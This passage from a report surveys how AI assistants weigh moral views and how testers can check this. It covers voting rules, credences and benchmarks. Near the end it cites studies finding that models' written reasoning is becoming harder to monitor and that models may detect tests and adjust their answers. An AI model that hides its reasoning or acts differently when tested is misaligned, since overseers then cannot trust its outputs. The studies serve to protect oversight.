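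*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* reports a similar improvement on ethically ambiguous cases. After fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model matched human judgments as well as GPT-4o did, although the older models BERT and RoBERTa still had a lower log loss.

Developers could replace the survey shares in the same loss with credences. The model would then give answers in proportion to those credences, which in the daughter's case was worse on average than always recommending disclosure.

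### Agents that weigh moral theories

Reinforcement learning agents that weigh moral theories predate today's chat assistants. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman built such agents for small grid worlds. Each agent had a credence in each theory and a function that scored actions according to that theory. If the theories share a scale, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) needs no new algorithm, because the agent can learn from a single reward, the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores.

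For theories without a common scale, they tried two kinds of voting. In Nash voting, each theory has its own learner with an equal budget of votes, which it can cast for or against any action at each step. The agent weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Spent votes aren't restored until the episode ends, so a learner may do better by saving some for a more important decision. Variance voting prevents such tactics because the agent itself estimates each action's long-run value under each theory, then applies variance normalisation and MEC.

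One test was a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. The agent can push a large man onto the track to stop it, flip a switch to send it towards two other people, or do nothing. With five people in the group, the values are:

| | Push the man | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

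Nash voting essentially never chose the switch, which neither theory ranks first. The theory with more credence spent its whole voting budget on its top-ranked option and won, so a credence of 51% had the same effect as one of 99%. In a simpler case where the only options were the switch and inaction, the number of people in danger also had no effect on the choice. Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when the agent faced two such cases in a row without knowing how serious the second would be.

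Variance voting did choose the switch when the credences were fairly close. In the table, both theories have the same spread across the three options, so normalising over those options doesn't favour either. The switch then has the highest total when the credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75.

The number of people in danger also affected the results of variance voting when there were only two options. Rescaling each two-option case on its own would always favour the more credible theory. Ecoffet and Lehman instead divide by a theory's average spread over all the situations the agent meets, so an unusually serious case gets more weight.

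Irrelevant options could still change the agent's choice, for the same reason as with the grant-maker's rat experiment. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that both theories rated worst, at −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The agent never chose doomsday, but in many cases it now did nothing where it had previously flipped the switch.

These agents relied on values that the researchers wrote by hand. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, get the judgments from a language model instead. They take an agent that can already do its task and train it further on the language model's feedback from five ethical perspectives. Their method pools the perspectives' degrees of belief in each action, which don't measure how much each perspective has at stake.

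In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) replaced credences with a ranking of moral theories, which owners, regulators or affected people would supply and which could include ties. Their planner checks each plan's possible outcomes for grounds for regret, which exist if another plan turned out better on some theory and the agent could have expected it to. The planner favours the plan with the least risk of regret.

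Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. When the two people's welfare ranked equally, the planner selected theft, because Hal was in greater danger. When Carla's welfare ranked first, Hal had to wait at home, because the planner allowed no risk to her for his sake. A strict ranking thus ignores the stakes, much as My Favourite Theory does. Kolker and colleagues also expect the computation required to grow exponentially with problem size, and recommend the planner only for small problems.

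### Credences that change with the option

So far each theory has had one credence per decision. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should depend on context because some theories are harder to apply in some situations. They suggest that a theory that judges actions by their consequences deserves less weight when the agent can't predict those consequences. They let this adjustment differ between the options in a single decision, and prove that the result can violate the weak Pareto principle, under which an agent should rank one option above another if every theory does.

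Szabo and Modgil give the example of a firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which requires it to calculate the consequences of each action, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which requires it to follow rules where there are any and calculate otherwise. Because the robot has little computing power, Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence in a theory by 0.1 wherever that theory relies on calculation. They then rescale the credences for each option so that they add up to 1.

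| | Value of saving the insulin | Credence used | Value of saving the patient | Credence used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories calculate the value of the insulin, so their credences for that option stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the patient, two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving lives, so it keeps its full weight, which rescaling raises to 0.87. The robot saves the patient, although both theories rank the insulin higher. With the original credences for both options, the insulin would have won by 2.2 to 1.2.

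Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of Berkeley admissions, women were admitted at a higher rate than men in each department but at a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

But the robot's choice depends on each theory's zero point, which is often arbitrary. Two-level utilitarianism assigns both options high values, so giving it more credence when scoring the patient raises the patient's total. Subtracting 3 from both values leaves the insulin one point ahead under that theory, but the totals become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient. The zero point can't affect the decision if the robot uses the same credences for every option. An assistant could therefore adjust its credences to the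 conversation but keep them the same for every option. If it can't predict how the father would react, it can treat that as uncertainty about the facts and average over his possible reactions.

### Written principles and the source of the credences

Developers can also write down the behaviour they want. A language model then produces example answers that follow this description, or judges which of two answers follows it better, and the developers train the assistant on the results. An and Du's labels came from a procedure of this kind.

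Precise principles are easier to check but more likely to fail in unusual cases. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that no precept such as "do not lie" is valid everywhere, so a moral assistant should work from abstract values, such as loyalty, and decide how they apply in each case. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025) proposes definite rules, but for how to answer rather than for what is right. It classes a model's uncertainty as low, medium or high and gives each level a written rule, such as deferring to an expert. The paper doesn't use these rules for training, though a judging model could apply them.

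Neither approach determines how much weight each view gets. Principles that include both honesty and compassion don't settle what the daughter should do, so the judging model has to decide how much each value counts, and its weighting may be specific to that model. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested many models using moral foundations theory, which describes people's morality through basic concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The models differed from one another and from a representative human sample, and the differences grew with the models' capabilities. A developer who switched to a stronger judge could therefore change the assistant's moral advice without changing the principles.

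Stating the credences openly avoids this. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking them from the system's designers or from a survey of the people concerned. They also show that if an agent receives the credences as an input and trains under many different ones, its developers can change them later without retraining it.

Users could also supply the credences. Szabo and Modgil imagine an assistant planning a holiday for Sally. She leans towards the destination with the smaller carbon footprint, and the assistant reminds her that she used to care most about good-value hotels. She replies that she will hardly be in the hotel this time, and from this the assistant learns how she weighs the two concerns in such a case. A similar conversation could help the daughter work out how much weight she gives to honesty.

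### What a combined recipe would need

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a system that already has several of the parts an assistant needs to weigh different views. Each person's reward model is a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions, so developers only need to estimate a new set of weights to add a person. When a question arrives, a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of reward models ranks them, and an explicit voting rule picks the winner. Developers can inspect the votes and change the rule or the jury without retraining the language model.

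Freedman tested the idea on simulated jurors whose moral priorities were meant to resemble those of people in the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. After 20 comparisons per juror, the estimated reward models ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs correctly. Four voting rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury was mixed. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter most when people disagree most, but the evidence is weak because the test used only three questions and simulated jurors.

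Freedman's main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. Adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the winner, so nine half-truths would have no more influence than one. But if 60% of the jurors held the honesty view and 40% the welfare view, telling the father everything would win in the first round, and asking him first would be no juror's first choice.

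For moral advice, developers could have each reward model represent a moral view instead of people. One would score answers by the honesty view and another by the welfare view. Raters or a judging model would need to assess each answer from an assigned view and give scores as well as rankings. Separate scores for each view would distinguish asking first from the half-truth.

Developers should state the aggregation rule, its credences and any exchange rate between the views. Those who trust the scale could train on the credence-weighted average, and those who don't could use bargaining or one of the losses based on voting rules. MARA could keep several answers in use when their totals are nearly equal. Separate scores also let developers check how the recommendation depends on the credences. Freedman suggests that a varied jury would be harder to exploit than a single reward model, because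 an answer would have to get undeserved high scores from many jurors at once. An assistant with only two views would get less of this protection.

The reward would also have to depend on the task. When a student asks why people disagree, it could measure coverage of a carefully checked list of views. When the daughter asks for advice, it could use the aggregated score, with a bonus for telling her if the recommendation depends on how much weight she gives to honesty. When an assistant manages her father's messages, the reward should score the assistant's actions, including checking with the daughter. A coverage reward might teach the assistant to answer the father's question about his scan with an essay on medical ethics, and An and Du's scheme might penalise checking with the daughter as an unclear decision.

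## Testing whether an assistant commits, weighs or surveys

Developers who train an assistant to weigh or survey moral views need to check that it does so. Most existing tests measure how many views an answer covers, whether the assistant treats opposing political sides alike, or how closely its choices match people's. These scores are useful, but testers can rarely tell from them which rule produced an answer. To find the rule, they can change one feature of a question and see whether the advice changes.

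### Coverage of views

OvertonBench measures how much of the range of reasonable views an answer covers. For one question,

coverage = number of views the answer represents ÷ number of reasonable views

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests which views a model's answer represents by asking the people who hold them. The study gave 1,208 Americans three questions each from a set of 60 about politics, religion, work and family. Participants wrote down their own opinions, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented them, and voted on other participants' statements. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one view. An answer covered a view if that group rated it at least 4 on average. A model's OvertonScore is the share of views its answers cover, averaged over all questions.

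Adjusted scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, where 1 means covering every view. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69.

Suppose people held only two views on the daughter's question. An answer that surveyed both could score 1, and one that committed to either would probably score 0.5. But advice to ask her father first might also score 1, if both groups felt it represented them, so the score can't distinguish surveying from weighing. It also can't distinguish spreading from committing, because an assistant that spreads still covers only one view in each answer.

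Coverage also doesn't measure whether a view deserves a place in the answer. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 views. Three of the models covered only two of them, for a score of 0.15, yet 82% of participants held one of those two. About 60 people answered each question, so the other 11 views had roughly one supporter each. A second version of the score weights each view by its number of supporters and gives these models 0.82. Weighting fixes the problem of tiny groups, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that researchers must still show separately that the views are valid, and that a narrow range of answers can be entirely appropriate when people strongly agree.

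Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with Model Slant, an earlier study in which people judged the political leaning of models' answers. Across seven models and 15 political questions, models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral (r = −0.41). OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions, but Model Slant ranked it as the second most slanted model. This may be because a bland centrist answer looks neutral but leaves out minority views. With only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

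Repeating the survey for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict participants' ratings on the political questions. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but each comparison replaced the human ratings for only one model and kept them for the other seven. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, largely because Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh in the human ranking to first. The predicted scores for three later models (0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro) are therefore rough estimates.

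Other evidence suggests caution about automated judges. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that leading models overestimated the number of distinct opinions in a text and misread concessions. A judge might wrongly count "His peace of mind matters, but he has a right to know" as covering both sides, though it concedes a point to the welfare view without recommending silence. Fu and colleagues, who trained models to cover more views, also relied on automated scoring, although their method kept its lead when they changed the scoring model.

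### Even-handedness

Developers run their own tests of political bias. Anthropic has published results for each of its models since February 2025, using a test that pairs prompts on the same topic from opposing political sides and checks whether the model treats them differently. According to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly matched Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a version with 1,350 paired prompts, while Llama 4 and GPT-5 scored lower. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed similarly to their predecessors on prompts about bias and integrity.

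The choice of grader affects the scores. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading 250 prompts with GPT-5 instead of Claude. The largest difference was for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

In a similar test for the daughter's question, one user might ask for a letter persuading her family to tell her father, and another for a letter persuading her family to keep quiet. An assistant would pass if it wrote both letters equally well. Passing would show that it can commit on request, but not what it recommends to someone who hasn't chosen a side.

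### Tests of moral judgement

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) was an early large survey of models' moral choices, using about 1,400 short dilemmas. Half had a clearly better option, and half were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, explain that the survey put each dilemma to 28 models many times, in six formats that varied the phrasing and the order of the options. It measured certainty, which is how reliably a model repeats its choice when the question stays the same, and consistency, which is how reliably it makes the same choice when the format changes. A model that always picks the first option listed is certain but inconsistent, because its choice changes when the options are reordered.

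In ambiguous dilemmas, most models chose each action about half the time. But a few large commercial models with extensive training on human preferences made firm choices and mostly agreed with one another. This is consistent with preference training narrowing a model's answers, but the survey compared different models, not the same model before and after training. An even split is also hard to interpret, because a model that spreads its answers across two credible views looks the same as one with no view.

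In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) tested whether making models less certain would bring their choices closer to people's. They used scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. To measure certainty, they started the model's reply with "Case" and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. Across 32 open models, confidence depended more on the model than on the moral question. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are unsure whether the car should swerve or stay on course, whereas most models were about equally confident on both questions.

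The researchers then applied dropout, which randomly switches off some of the links a model uses to relate one part of a text to another. At a rate of 10%, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to average human preferences, seven moved further away and one didn't change. Llama-3.1-70B's distance from those preferences fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

It would be easy to conclude that the models had learned to hedge, but the measurements don't support this. Kwon and colleagues divided uncertainty into two parts:

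total entropy = average entropy within each scenario + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the choice depends on the scenario. A model that gives case 1 a probability of 90% in every scenario has a total entropy of 0.47 bits, all of it within scenarios. A model that gives case 1 a probability of 99% in half the scenarios and 1% in the rest has a total entropy of 1 bit, but only 0.08 bits within scenarios, because its choice in each scenario is nearly certain. Dropout raised total entropy mainly by raising mutual information, while average entropy within scenarios hardly changed. So the models' choices depended more on the scenario, but within each scenario they were, on average, about as predictable as before.

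Kwon and colleagues note that dropout reduced agreement with people on some dimensions, such as age and species, and that extra randomness may be undesirable when the stakes are high. They would prefer models to learn moral uncertainty from their training data.

Inspect Evals' *MORU*, short for Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty, uses less familiar cases. In one, a research team on Jupiter's moon Europa must decide whether to drill faster, which would probably kill any organisms near the drill. The benchmark has 67 scenarios in each of three languages, and language models grade the answers on up to 16 yes-or-no criteria. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 overall, GPT-5 mini 0.82, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.74, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast 0.71 each. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also one of the two graders, so its score depends partly on its own grading.

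Two of the criteria are relevant to weighing. Epistemic Humility, on which the models scored between 0.70 and 0.89, requires an answer to acknowledge uncertainty but still offer a reasoned view. Scope Sensitivity, on which they scored between 0.70 and 0.83, requires an answer to treat harm as worse when it is more severe or affects more beings. An assistant fully committed to utilitarianism would meet the Scope Sensitivity criterion without giving other theories any weight. Some other criteria reward particular moral positions, such as taking precautions for unfamiliar beings that might be sentient. The overall score therefore combines how well a model handles uncertainty with how far it agrees with those positions.

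### Changing one feature at a time

Two rules that give the same advice on one question may respond differently when the question changes. The test must use a contested question, because most rules agree on easy cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* similarly finds that models can look aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones.

The table shows what four rules predict for the daughter's question, with credences of 0.6 in the honesty view and 0.4 in the welfare view. Each cell gives the recommendation before and after the change.

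| Change | My Favourite Theory | Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) | Borda rule | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can't ask first, and silence rises from 10 to 30 on the welfare view | Tell everything both times | Tell everything, then say nothing | Tell everything both times | Half-truth both times |
| The honesty view splits into two versions | Tell everything, then say nothing | Ask first both times | Ask first both times | A compromise both times |
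| The half-truth disappears from the options | Tell everything both times | Ask first both times | Ask first, then tell everything | A compromise both times |
| The half-truth replaces asking first | Tell everything both times | Ask first, then tell everything | Tell everything both times | Ask first, then half-truth |

These four tests are proposals for chat assistants, and their predictions come from the definitions of the rules, not from experiments. Ecoffet and Lehman ran similar tests on simpler grid-world agents, varying the number of people in danger and adding a terrible option.

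Testers should start by asking the assistant the same question many times, a method researchers already use widely. An assistant that recommends disclosure 60% of the time and silence 40% of the time has a 28% chance of giving the same advice three times in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Testers also need a category for answers that survey several views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used a language model to label answers as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The paper argues that alignment training combines the content of several of the original model's answers into one longer answer. An assistant that gives ten similar answers could therefore be surveying several views each time rather than committing to one.

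**Raising the stakes.** Testers can fix the credences by having the daughter state how confident she is in each view. If her credence in honesty is 0.6 and asking first isn't an option, MEC switches to silence when silence is worth more than 15 on the welfare view. At 0.8, it switches only above 40. An assistant that only reacts to alarming details would probably switch at the same point in both cases. But an assistant that never switches might still be weighing the views, because variance normalisation would cancel much of the increase in stakes.

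In a more realistic version, the daughter could mention that her father attempted suicide after an earlier diagnosis. This raises the stakes on the welfare view, but it might also persuade a supporter of honesty to make an exception. Testers should therefore ask the assistant separately what each view would recommend.

One prompt presents honesty as a single view with a credence of 0.6. Another splits it into two versions, one about the father's choices and one about deceit, with a credence of 0.3 each. An assistant following My Favourite Theory should switch from disclosure to silence on the second prompt, but one following My Favourite Option shouldn't. The second prompt also gives honesty more space, which would probably push a suggestible assistant towards disclosure, so a switch to silence would be strong evidence for My Favourite Theory.

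**Removing a poor option.** Only the Borda rule's recommendation should change when the half-truth is removed. However, half-truths in the training comparisons may have led an assistant's reward model to favour compromises, and changing the options in a prompt wouldn't reveal this. Developers would have to train two reward models, one on comparisons that include half-truths and one on comparisons that don't, and compare how they rank the remaining answers.

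**Swapping the compromise.** Blending and weighing both favour asking first when the alternatives are full disclosure and silence. If the half-truth replaces asking first as the compromise, an assistant that blends will recommend the half-truth, while one that weighs will recommend full disclosure. Choosing the half-truth doesn't prove the assistant is blending, though, because training with the pessimistic reward formula would lead to the same choice.

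### Other reasons for an answer to change

Forced choices are easy to count, but they leave the assistant no room to survey. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) warns that two-option dilemmas risk oversimplifying moral judgement. Free text allows any of the five behaviours but is harder to classify. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) coded 31 answers to trolley problems. One began by saying there was no one right answer, presented a common argument for diverting the trolley and gave a confidence rating of 8, but never made a choice. Anyone who recorded only the rating would have counted it as a firm commitment. Using both formats would show which option an assistant picks when it has to choose and whether it surveys when it doesn't have to choose.

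Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer even if the meaning stays the same. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring three things separately: how much a model's answers change when only the prompt's form changes, where they stand relative to a reference point, and how wide a range they cover. For the daughter's question, testers could write several equivalent versions of each prompt. If rewording alone changes the advice in 15% of cases and raising the stakes changes it in 18%, the stakes probably had little effect.

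The user's own opinion can also affect the answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the range of claims in real discussions, and finds that models cover less of that range once the user reveals a belief. An assistant might advise a daughter to stay silent only because she mentions that she dreads the conversation. Testers should keep such remarks the same before and after each change, then repeat the test with users who lean towards each side.

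Asking the assistant which rule it followed isn't a reliable test. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had a small model select relevant moral considerations before judging a case. In one example, an ethics commission had reprimanded a fire chief over wood from felled trees. The model had to judge his punishment from the perspective of someone who valued both ethical conduct in public service and forgiveness for honest mistakes. It selected ten considerations, explicitly mentioned only two in its reasoning and firmly approved the punishment, although the correct label was "ambiguous". Similarly, an assistant might describe the stakes on both views of the father's case but give the same advice however high they were. Its advice as the stakes vary would then be better evidence of its rule than its explanation.

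Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better can solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also give a model more control over what it writes in that reasoning.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. This makes it harder to tell when a model suspects a test and adjusts its answers.

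A prompt with two named theories, credences and a table of scores looks like a philosophy exam, and a model trained on the literature might calculate expected choiceworthiness just because of the format. Testers should also use ordinary messages that convey the same information in passing. If an assistant responds to the stakes in the numerical version but not in the ordinary one, it can calculate expected choiceworthiness but doesn't use it when giving advice.
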